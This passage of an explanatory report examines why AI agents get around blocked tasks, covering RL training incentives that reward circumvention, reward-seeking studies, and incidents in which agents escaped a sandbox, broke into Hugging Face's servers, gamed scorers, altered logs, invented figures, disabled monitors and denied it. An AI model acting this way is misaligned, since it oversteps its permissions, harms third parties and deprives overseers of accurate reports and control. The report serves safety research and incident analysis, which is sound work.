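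Differences between developers also seem too large for capability to explain alone. This fits the UK AI Security Institute's earlier finding that resistance to attack depends mainly on developers' effort. A company cannot assume that upgrading its invoice agent will make it more or less likely to respect the lock, so it has to repeat the test after each upgrade.

### Contrived scenes and suspicious models

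Researchers built these situations to provoke bad behaviour, and some searched for the most striking examples. Turtayev and colleagues offered prizes for examples of misbehaviour and received 295 submissions, which contributors could refine until they met the judges' criteria. In one of the nine winning entries, an agent loosened the definition of a suspicious transaction and edited an audit report to satisfy an automatic check. This shows that an agent can misbehave in this way, but it can't be used to estimate how often agents do.

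The UK AI Security Institute has made a broader criticism of research on AI scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. According to the Center for AI Safety's summary, the institute argues that some studies rely on anecdotes from unrealistic settings, lack control conditions and exaggerate their findings. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis, cautions that shutdown experiments show the behaviour is possible without showing that it is common.

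The violation rates also apply only to blocked tasks. If one real task in 200 is blocked and an agent breaks a rule on 40% of those, it would do so on one task in 500 overall, or about twice a day if it handled 1,000 tasks a day. The experiments help estimate the 40%, but not how often real work is blocked. Even the 40% may be different in another setting. In two of Li and colleagues' scenarios, agents had to report nearly the same kind of statistical analysis, but they broke the rules in 66.7% of runs for a journal submission and only 4.5% for a grant renewal.

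Comparisons within an experiment are more convincing. Lee and colleagues tested agents with and without persistence in the same artificial offices, so the artificial setting alone cannot explain why violations rose. It could still make the effect of persistence larger or smaller than in a real office.

A model that suspects a test might behave better to pass it, or worse if it takes the obstacle for a puzzle. Google DeepMind's team found signs of the latter. In 33% of the cases where Gemini failed to comply with a shutdown, its written reasoning included doubts about whether the message was part of the real challenge. The figure was 89% among the rarer failures that came after an explicit warning to comply.

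Biyani and colleagues tried to make their tests less recognisable by using the developers' real conversations. Two other models estimated the probability that a transcript came from a test. Their estimates averaged 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, 0.79 for the developers' conversations and 0.81 for transcripts from actual use. The rate of non-compliance in the developers' conversations was between the rates on the two benchmarks, so there is no clear sign that more recognisable tests made agents behave better or worse. If agents would make similar estimates, they may often treat ordinary work as a likely test too.

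## Training studies: what rewarding persistence and passed checks teaches

Developers shape how an agent responds to a blocked task before anyone tests it. Much of this happens during reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts it based on its scores. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) places RL third in the usual training sequence, after a model has learned to predict text and then to imitate worked examples. RL for agents now covers about a million environments, each with its own tasks and tools, and on balance uses more computing power than learning to predict text.

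### How a verifier trains an agent

When the score comes from an automatic check, developers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Suppose a developer trains the invoice agent in a simulated accounts department, and the verifier counts the invoices that still have no status. Training on one night's work then goes like this:

1. The agent attempts the same night ten times, making slightly different choices each time.
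2. The verifier gives an attempt 1 if every invoice has a status, and 0 otherwise.
3. The training software works out each attempt's advantage. In a common method called GRPO, this is the score minus the average of the ten, divided by their standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary).
4. The software makes the choices in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.
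5. The process repeats with other nights and other tasks.

On an ordinary night, five of the ten attempts might pass. The average and standard deviation are then both 0.5, so each pass has an advantage of +1 and each failure has an advantage of −1.

Now suppose the controller has locked the books. Eight attempts end in an error, one stops and writes to the controller, and one gets around the lock and gives every invoice a status. Only the last passes, so the average reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3. The passing attempt has an advantage of +3, because a pass counts for more when passes are rarer. The attempt that wrote to the controller has an advantage of −0.33, the same as the eight that ended in an error. Training therefore makes getting around the lock more likely and honest reporting less likely, which is the opposite of what the developer wanted.

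The verifier checks only the final statuses, so any two routes to the same statuses earn the same score. It also rewards persistence, though nobody planned this, because an attempt that stops early always scores 0, while one that continues may score 1. Unless the developer deducts points for time taken or gives credit for a justified stop, continuing never scores worse than stopping.

If all ten attempts fail on the locked night, they all score 0, none has an advantage, and the model does not change. A broken task is therefore fairly harmless until an agent finds a way to cheat on it. A more capable agent may learn bad habits from tasks that had no effect on its predecessor.

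### Which habits spread

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a model from the company Reflection AI, gives a formula for how behaviours spread over many attempts. In each round of training, a behaviour gains

Δθ = κη · π · Ā

Here π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is their average advantage, and κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. The gain is on a logarithmic scale, so equal gains multiply the behaviour's weight by equal factors.

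Suppose 30% of a model's attempts pass the verifier through honest work and 3% pass by cheating. Each passing attempt gets the same advantage, so honest work is reinforced ten times as much per round and its lead grows. On a hard task where 1% of attempts pass honestly and 3% pass by cheating, cheating is reinforced three times as much. On an impossible task, only cheating is reinforced. Training with the same verifier can therefore reinforce honest work on easy tasks and cheating on hard ones. Since a single model learns from both, the result depends on the mix of tasks.

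Beam's developers compared predicted with actual gains in reward across 318 training runs. A model's behaviour before RL helped predict its behaviour afterwards, but some behaviours became much more or less common. Predictions improved when the developers also accounted for how much reward each behaviour earned. So RL mostly acts on behaviours the model already has, which gives developers a reason to look for rare cheating before training.

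Training can make a behaviour more common even if the behaviour does not affect reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a small simulation where reward depended on a hidden quality of each action. A trait that had no effect on reward became more common when it tended to accompany good actions and rarer when it tended to accompany bad ones. These changes closely followed the Price equation, which biologists use to relate a trait's spread to its covariance with reproductive success. The trait could not spread if no action showed it. In an agent, a willingness to work around obstacles might spread in this way alongside the persistence that helps it complete hard tasks. The simulation makes this plausible but is not evidence that it has happened in a full-scale training run.

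Language models can learn to exploit loopholes that nobody has pointed out to them. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, trained models in four environments, each with a different weakness, and the models often learned to exploit the weakness for reward. One environment let the model tamper with its reward, and another had it evaluate its own work.

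### OpenAI's review of its own training

Researchers built those loopholes on purpose. The best evidence about a leading developer's ordinary training comes from a review OpenAI carried out after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. OpenAI published the results that August in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The company searched the written reasoning, actions and final outputs from millions of attempts in past training and testing, including the training of the internal research model mainly responsible for the break-in.

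Cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In the vast majority of cases, agents found answers on public websites or in a project's version history. OpenAI notes that it is hard to say where cheating begins because developers often want agents to find shortcuts. Other cases were much clearer. One agent had to recreate a software library and could only test inputs against a hidden copy. It gained access to the copy, submitted it as its own work and earned a positive reward.

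Some agents also tried to hide their cheating from the automatic grader by erasing or altering their outputs or message logs. They stated this aim explicitly in their written reasoning. None of the tampering OpenAI observed changed the logs its graders and monitors used. OpenAI found little evidence that agents tried to deceive human reviewers, which is consistent with training where the automatic grader's score determined the reward.

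OpenAI trains its models to work together through a collaboration tool. The review found that, in rare cases, agents without the tool also learned to leave messages for one another in shared infrastructure. Often, an agent first saved notes for itself or tested a system, and other agents then found the notes and inferred that they were not alone. OpenAI believes that training with the official tool led to this habit by rewarding cooperation.

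In one of the training runs, the overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed fairly constant, which hid a sharp rise in serious cases, such as sharing data that other agents were not supposed to have.

OpenAI made this review in hindsight, which it says improved its searches. That probably made the review more thorough, but it does not show that anyone could have predicted the trends. OpenAI also reports no comparison run with different rewards or fewer faulty tasks. Part of the increase may reflect growing skill, because a more capable agent succeeds at workarounds that an earlier version would have tried and failed at. But OpenAI did confirm that individual cheats earned reward, and training would be expected to make rewarded behavior more common.

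### What broken tools taught

Agents also increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings during one of these runs, especially when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. One agent had to edit a post on a simulated social media site to show a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent searched its environment, gave itself full administrator rights and changed the time directly, and the verifier accepted the result.

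OpenAI unintentionally gave agents impossible tasks during training. On 8 May 2026, in a training run without internet access, an agent received a spreadsheet task that relied on online documents. It worked on the task for a long time and tried but failed to reach the internet through a service meant for installing software. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note on the same service asking other agents to upload the file.

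The company tries to repair faulty training tasks, but says unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors make it hard to find them all at this scale. Lambert puts Beam's RL run at more than 100 million attempts. If one in 1,000 involved a broken tool, more than 100,000 attempts would have trained the model in how to deal with one.

More dependable training environments would therefore have helped alignment. Unlike adding retries to a finished agent, fixing the training environment changes what the agent learns to do. In the invoice example, an accidental lock means the agent can earn reward that night only by overstepping, and fixing the lock lets it earn reward through honest work.

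But dependable tools would not have prevented every case. The agent that copied the hidden library could have done the task honestly but exploited a security hole instead. An agent trained only where everything works would also get no practice with real obstacles, such as the controller's lock.

The developer could remove accidental faults, add deliberate ones, and use a verifier that rewards the agent for reporting them clearly. If the attempt that wrote to the controller scored 1 and the one that got around the lock scored 0, their advantages would swap to +3 and −0.33. The verifier would need a list of which tasks are blocked, because rewarding every stop would teach the agent to give up on solvable tasks. Developers know which tasks they have blocked deliberately, but usually not which ones are blocked by accident.

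OpenAI is now using reward models more widely to check for unsafe or misaligned behaviour during RL, and is training its models to be more honest about their failures. It is also setting thresholds for how severe a problem must be before it intervenes in a training run. But a reward model is another grader, so an agent may learn to satisfy it without learning what its developers wanted.

### From passing a check to pleasing the grader

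An agent that passes by editing tests may have learned only that trick, or it may have learned more generally to work out what the grader rewards and provide it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this general tendency reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking agent and an aligned one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

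The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on invented articles, memos and academic papers, about 9,000 for each copy. In one set, the grader preferred one programming style and another authority preferred the opposite. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. The other authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional EU law. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies could not just imitate an example. The measure of reward-seeking is

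gap = R(grader for, other against) − R(grader against, other for)

where R is how often the model uses the style. If it does so 70% of the time when the grader favours the style and 30% when the other authority does, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that gives both equal weight has a gap of zero.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one RL run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in favour of the grader over each of the three other authorities grew from early to late in training. Gaps between those three changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main task sets, but results were mixed on the other two.

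They then tested honesty by requiring the agent to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. This time, the invented documents described a grader that rewarded finishing at all costs and leaders who demanded honesty, or the reverse.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke its promise, grader said to reward finishing | Broke its promise, grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
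|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before the extra training. When the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint broke fewer promises than the early one. A test that appeared to grade honesty could therefore have suggested that more RL made the model more dependably honest, though the improvement would have lasted only as long as the model believed the grader rewarded honesty.

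*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, gives a simple example that needed no invented documents. When a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, the model answered 4.

Training a model to cheat seems to strengthen the general tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks until they learned to pass by altering the tests. Højmark and colleagues compared them with the original models on one choice of programming style. After the training, the gap in the grader's favour was larger, rising from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned altering tests, so the models had apparently learned more than how to alter them.

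Højmark and colleagues summarise an Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025), as finding that rewarding a model for behaviour its developers did not intend can cause misalignment in situations unlike the training tasks. They suggest that the model comes to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task properly. One partial remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the exploit is allowed, so that it earns reward without going against instructions. Højmark and colleagues warn that models may still generalise from this in undesirable ways. If cheating spreads like this, a false pass on one training task can make the agent less trustworthy on others.

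The evidence for growing reward-seeking is still narrow. Højmark and colleagues studied one training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) applied their method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had cautioned that a negative result on a new model could mean either that the model does not seek reward or that the invented documents had not worked properly. The failed replication is therefore weak evidence about RL in general, but a good reason not to assume that every training run has the same effect as o3's.

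OpenAI helped produce both the o3 results and the review of its own training, so most public evidence on these trends at full scale concerns one company's models. Højmark and colleagues also cite related findings from Anthropic. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. A search of written reasoning, such as OpenAI's, would miss such cases. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. These findings show that a model can take its grader into account, but not that it would satisfy the grader at its users' expense.

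### Varied training and general strategies

Developers train agents on varied tasks partly so that they will cope with unfamiliar ones, which is a reliability goal. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that variety may also favour reward-seeking. If training lasts 1,000 rounds, a trick that works in only one environment can earn reward in about 100 rounds when there are ten environments, but in only about one round when there are 1,000. Working out what the grader will reward can earn reward in every round in both cases.

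In this model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if the environments are varied enough. The boundary is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot, so if reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, multiplying the variety by about the same factor each time makes up for it.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026) develops this kind of reasoning into a general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The paper is from Apollo Research, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can address the cause of an unwanted trait. The researchers checked it on several RL set-ups and models. It too predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across environments.

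Doing what the user intends also works across environments. If every verifier rewarded exactly what developers intended, varied training could favour this strategy just as much as reward-seeking, and developers could not distinguish the two by their scores. But each verifier with a loophole gives reward-seeking an advantage. Adding environments to make an agent robust could therefore make it less aligned if the new verifiers are poor, and a developer that builds a million environments will find it hard to check every one.

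### Remembering instructions

In one case, training for reliability directly improved alignment. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. When it trained its long-running model to remember them better, the model stayed aligned for longer. OpenAI describes this in a single sentence of *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* and gives no figures, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

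The result makes sense, because an agent with no aim that conflicts with a rule can still break the rule if it loses track of it. The invoice agent might start the night with an instruction to leave locked books alone, then process thousands of invoice lines and lose track of the instruction before it reaches the lock. Remembering instructions better makes the agent more likely both to finish the right task and to respect the limit.

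Training an agent to remember rules better helps only if it breaks them because it forgets them. The same OpenAI model was more persistent than earlier ones, which stopped and returned to the user when they hit the limits of a sandbox. Forgetting was also seldom the reason that agents in the office experiments by Lee and colleagues broke a rule. A company could test whether its invoice agent forgets the rule about locked books by repeating the rule immediately before each attempt to write to the database. If the agent still writes to locked books, training its memory will not help.

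## Incident reports: agents that worked around their limits

Agents have also overstepped in ordinary research work, where nobody was trying to provoke them. One was the long-running OpenAI model whose internal use the company paused. During an internal evaluation, it took part in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions, which ask for results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Its sandbox blocked outside access, so the model spent an hour finding a weakness, got out and published its results.

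According to OpenAI, earlier models had given up at the same limit. They were less persistent and found no weakness, so they may have stopped because they were stuck rather than because they respected the sandbox. OpenAI's instruction conflicted with the contest's, much as the maths problems conflicted with the shutdown message in Palisade's experiments. But the word "only" made it fairly clear which instruction should take priority, and the blocked connection was another reason to stop and ask. The harm was small, but OpenAI could not undo it. Although the company quickly closed the submission, other contestants had already seen the model's method, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

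On another task, the same model tried to retrieve private solutions that other systems had submitted. When a security scanner blocked it, it found a way past the scanner and told the user what it was doing. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so OpenAI built a monitor that reviews a whole run and can pause it. On 20 July 2026, the company reported no serious circumvention since restoring limited access. The same day, it found evidence that agents it was testing elsewhere had broken into Hugging Face.

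### The Hugging Face break-in

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether an agent can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. An agent proves its success by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the test on tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes with no direct internet access. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off the safeguards that block cyberattacks in its products.

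The two detailed accounts of the incident are OpenAI's own technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The second is by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI.

All the sandboxes could reach one internal service, which agents used to install software packages. OpenAI had set it up to keep agents away from public sites and to make its research systems more reliable. In May, during training, agents had begun leaving notes for one another on the service. On 26 June they gained administrator rights over it. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but decided the run did not have to stop.

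It continued until 4 July, when the agents' traffic crashed the service. Investigators discovered the unauthorised administrator access only after the crash. Like the Therac-20's blown fuses, the crash exposed a problem that a sturdier service might have hidden for longer. OpenAI replaced the service with a clean copy, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July.

On 8 July, an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that it could not solve its task in the intended way. It noticed that other agents were using the same service and left a message there asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had exchanged over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

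The agents soon worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could have submitted the right answer to any task and passed. But they had read the paper that describes the test, and they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent days trying to fool a check that OpenAI was not using. Some tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, and others tried to alter the records of their own work or tamper with the scorer.

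Some agents tried to learn more about the scorer from records stored at Hugging Face. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face passwords and access tokens that people had accidentally exposed on the internet, and posted them for the others. The next morning an agent got Hugging Face's servers to disclose internal files, and that afternoon another ran its own commands on them. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to help, and about 700 eventually took part.

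In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one machine to having administrative access across several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and copied private data, some of which they put in public repositories. They also broke into a customer's rented workspace at Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack.

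Early on 12 July many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same time. Wijk and colleagues do not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 20 July, while investigating an alert about its own systems, OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible.

Agents running on a different internal model caused some of that later trouble. On 19 July they found credentials that earlier agents had left in the package service and used them to regain administrator access. The earlier agents' progress was still saved after their runs ended, just as the invoice agent still has its old list and password when a monitoring program restarts it.

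### Reliability measures the agents built themselves

The agents gave one another much of what engineers build into a harness. They backed up their notes in case a sandbox was reset. PHASEONE10841 was running low on its computing budget, so it handed its findings to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent then sent out hundreds of work assignments. Others set up automatic logs to track resets. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

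These measures helped the group pursue its aim of cheating. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time.

The agents also had rules for holding or vetoing one another's actions, which sometimes restrained them. One agent found access to an email account and asked whether it should write to a researcher to request private data. Another vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent complied. But another time, an agent announced a risky step, gave the others only about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none answered in time.

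Some mistakes limited what the group achieved. Some agents crashed their own runs while experimenting, and others wasted effort on confident but false theories about when resets would occur. But their biggest mistake, believing the scorer was stricter than it was, led them to do more. An agent that understood the scorer could have submitted a false answer on 8 July and would have had no reason to go near Hugging Face. In the earlier model of verifiers, a stricter check reduces false passes, but here the agents' belief in a stricter check led them from cheating on a test to attacking another company.

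### Was persistence the cause?

OpenAI attributes the incident to a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The link to hard tasks is strong. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's evaluations. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved.

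Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the test's programs cannot be attacked through the intended flaw. Even 30% would be about 270 tasks, so models must have passed at least 70 or so of these in some other way. They could do this without OpenAI noticing because its scorer did not check which flaw they had used.

OpenAI also found that participation could rise with reasoning effort, the amount of reasoning it allowed an agent to do. Because OpenAI chose the effort settings, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of agents that chose when to stop. But more time might have given agents more chances to find the message board without making them more willing to break rules.

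The model that did most of the damage was unusual in ways other than its persistence. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained both to persist and to collaborate. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. Comparing how often each model's agents took part would require knowing how many agents ran on each model in total, and OpenAI withheld some figures about the size of the experiments. The research model was also trained while agents had unintended access to a message board and the internet, so it may have learned to look for both.

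Agents also followed each other's example. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found at least one agent that refused to take part, but refusals were rare.

A persistent agent with an impossible task needs an acceptable way to give up. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Some thought it was not their job, while others saw no easy way to do it and did not look for one. This resembles the experiments in which cheating fell once agents could flag a broken task, but nobody has repeated ExploitGym with that option to see whether it would have prevented the attack.

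### Two accounts of the motive

OpenAI's report describes agents that "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer. The researchers had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could have several motives.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---:|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
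| Task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model labeled about 60 of the agents as mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. These figures are rough. Wijk and colleagues did not check the labels in detail, and they warn that the two leading motives are often hard to separate, because an agent might look for old records to find either answers or clues about scoring.

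Still, their account fits the sequence of events better. The agents had worked out how to produce the right flags two days before they found the Hugging Face credentials, so most had little need for stolen answers. OpenAI's report also describes attempts to hide cheating from the grader, so the two accounts differ mainly in emphasis. But the difference affects how worrying the incident is, because copying an answer spoils one result, while a general way to fool the scorer would make every result unreliable, including those that developers use to decide whether a model is safe.

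### What OpenAI disclosed later

Besides Hugging Face, agents also affected a German wiki for software developers. Between May and July, they made roughly 17,000 posts on the wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, reconstructed the posts from the wiki's edit history.

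A human moderator had been deleting the posts. In a timeline on his blog, the programmer Simon Willison dates the agents' response to 19 June. They noticed that someone was deleting pages in alphabetical order and began making backup copies whose names would sort last. An engineer would call this redundancy in an ordinary system, but on the wiki a volunteer had to clean up after agents that were undoing the deletions.

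OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters reported it (Fortune, 2026). In a statement published in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had considered the episode similar to misalignment it had already described publicly. It also accepted that it needed to expand its disclosure practices.

OpenAI then introduced a voluntary reporting framework and published six cases in September. By mid-October the total was 19, most of them from May or June (*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Forlini, 2026). In many of these cases, an agent lacked something it needed but kept going. The table draws on that report and on two accounts of the September cases: *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) and *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

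| What stood in the way | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| A government website refused a request for data | Got past the access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed records |
| A task in a test required a payment | Paid from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it |
| The agent could not find earnings figures for a California county | Used exposed credentials without permission, then invented the figures |
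| Instructions required a web citation, but the agent had solved the problem with its own code | Uploaded a file to the web so that it could cite it |
| Agents told to use only local files could not read one another's | Uploaded a workbook to public websites |

The agent that downloaded the hospital records repeatedly questioned whether this was ethical but continued. The automatic grader for its task did not consistently flag the behaviour and marked some of the responses correct. The agent that used the wallet reasoned that the wallet's owner had effectively abandoned the money. OpenAI discovered that payment in September, almost three months after it happened.

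A check for only an answer or a link would have counted both the invented earnings figures and the made-up citation as finished work. A company that measured these agents by completed tasks would have rated them reliable.

Persistence is a weak explanation for two other cases, because neither agent had an obvious obstacle to overcome. In one, an unreleased OpenAI model wrote notes to itself during training to ignore its developers' messages and feel no duty to be subservient. OpenAI found 27 such notes. In the other, a model that OpenAI used as an automatic grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

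### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had weakened the systems meant to detect their misbehaviour. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol turned off security alerts on 3 October while repairing a testing system. It had been instructed not to send messages on the workplace chat app. Three days later, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it had not.

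The Korea Times reports that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation and had not determined whether the agents were following instructions overzealously or tended to evade monitoring. In the first case, the agents could have taken a routine instruction too literally. If the alerts went out through the chat app, switching them off was one way to comply. Similarly, the invoice agent might stop reporting locked books if its manager asked it to stop sending so many emails.

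Overzealousness explains the second case less well. An agent copying code might remove a monitor by accident or because the monitor got in the way, but neither would explain why it denied doing so. The agent might have lost track of its earlier actions or been trying to conceal them. OpenAI had also seen several other agents start programs with monitoring switched off.

Whatever the reason a monitor is removed, staff are less likely to catch the agent's next mistake without it, even an innocent one. Engineers can make the monitor fail-safe by designing the agent to stop when the monitor is removed.

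### How overreach and deception combine

METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, covers a wider range of developers. It lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention, and grades each for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions). METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

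Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent in the catalogue effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

Overreach gives an agent a reason to deceive whenever its work is checked. If it used a forbidden shortcut to pass a verifier, it has to hide the shortcut for the pass to count. The Hugging Face records support this explanation. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed clear interest in altering the records of their actions, and about 7% succeeded in small tests. In every case Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' stated reason was to fool the automatic scorer. The agents rarely wrote about deceiving people, though one that submitted harmful code to Hugging Face gave it a harmless description.

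But agents that work around their limits don't always hide it. The long-running model told its user that it was getting past the scanner, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack wrote openly in their private reasoning about how to cheat. This openness helped investigators greatly, but they may not always have it. OpenAI's October cases also weaken METR's reassurance about monitoring, because a monitor can catch only the agents that leave it running.

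The catalogue cannot show how likely an overreaching agent is to deceive. METR judged more than 100 solutions from its own evaluations to be cheating, but included only the 18 incidents it found most interesting in a quick review. Another 24 came from public documents, mostly Anthropic's reports on its models, and two came from companies that wanted to remain anonymous. Deceptive incidents are probably more likely to seem interesting, so their share of the catalogue, 25 of 44, may be too high for overreach in general.

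The catalogue does show that the problem extends beyond OpenAI, as does a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Agents in that test were supposed to attack only a simulated network, but they went outside the permitted area 19 times. OpenAI reports that its own GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two of these events and that another company's models were responsible for the rest. The institute had given the agents live internet access and switched off their safeguards against cyberattacks, so this test too measured the agents' abilities more than their behavior in normal use.

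### Did the agents seek power?

The agents in the Hugging Face attack sought power in the sense that they gained access nobody had meant them to have. OpenAI had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created on its systems. This closely resembles the invoice agent giving itself a permanent administrator's account.

There is much less evidence that the agents wanted access for its own sake. The agent that took over from PHASEONE10841 hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs it had to attack. When a search found no connection, it seemed to lose interest, although its transcript ends soon afterwards. Agents that lost their stolen credentials on 13 July mostly noted the loss, waited, or reported it to the other agents.

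Some agents risked or ended their own runs so that others could learn how the scorer worked. One with a large remaining budget decided that its prospects were already poor and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." This fits Bostrom's observation that an agent may have little reason to protect one process if copies will carry on with the same goal. An agent driven to preserve itself would not do this. "Only finishing the task" is also too simple a description, because these agents had given up on their own tasks and were helping a group that nobody had told them to join.

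The agents' goals made no difference to the immediate damage to Hugging Face, which had to find the intruders, shut them out and replace its credentials. It attracted the attack only by storing records that might be useful. Any organisation that holds something an agent could use to finish a task could become a target for the same reason.

The motive matters more for preventing the next incident. If agents overstep only because a task is impossible, fixing the task or rewarding an honest report that it cannot be done should remove most of their reason to overstep. Agents that valued access in itself would keep looking for it on ordinary tasks. The message board's activity was concentrated on unsolved tasks, which suggests that the first explanation covers most of what happened. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances,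 so their findings do not show how far a task-driven agent would go.

### How common are such incidents?

The Hugging Face investigation comes closer than most reports to giving a rate. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 used the main message board, which is at most about 6% if there were 20,000 or more in total. But this was a hacking test with many impossible tasks and some safeguards switched off, so the percentage is a poor guide to how often an agent in an office would do the same. OpenAI has since tested what difference its production safeguards would have made.

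For the other incidents, even a rough rate is impossible to estimate, because nineteen published cases could come from thousands of agent runs or from hundreds of millions. In a follow-up letter to OpenAI, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had exceeded its authorised limits. OpenAI had not answered this in its earlier reply.

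There are probably more cases than the known ones. OpenAI discovered several of those months after they happened, and its framework allows it to keep others private. A second Fortune article (2026) reports that in September the Nightingale Collective found more websites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had acted without permission. The known cases are concentrated in May and June, but it is unclear whether agents misbehaved more in those months or OpenAI searched those records more thoroughly after the Hugging Face attack.

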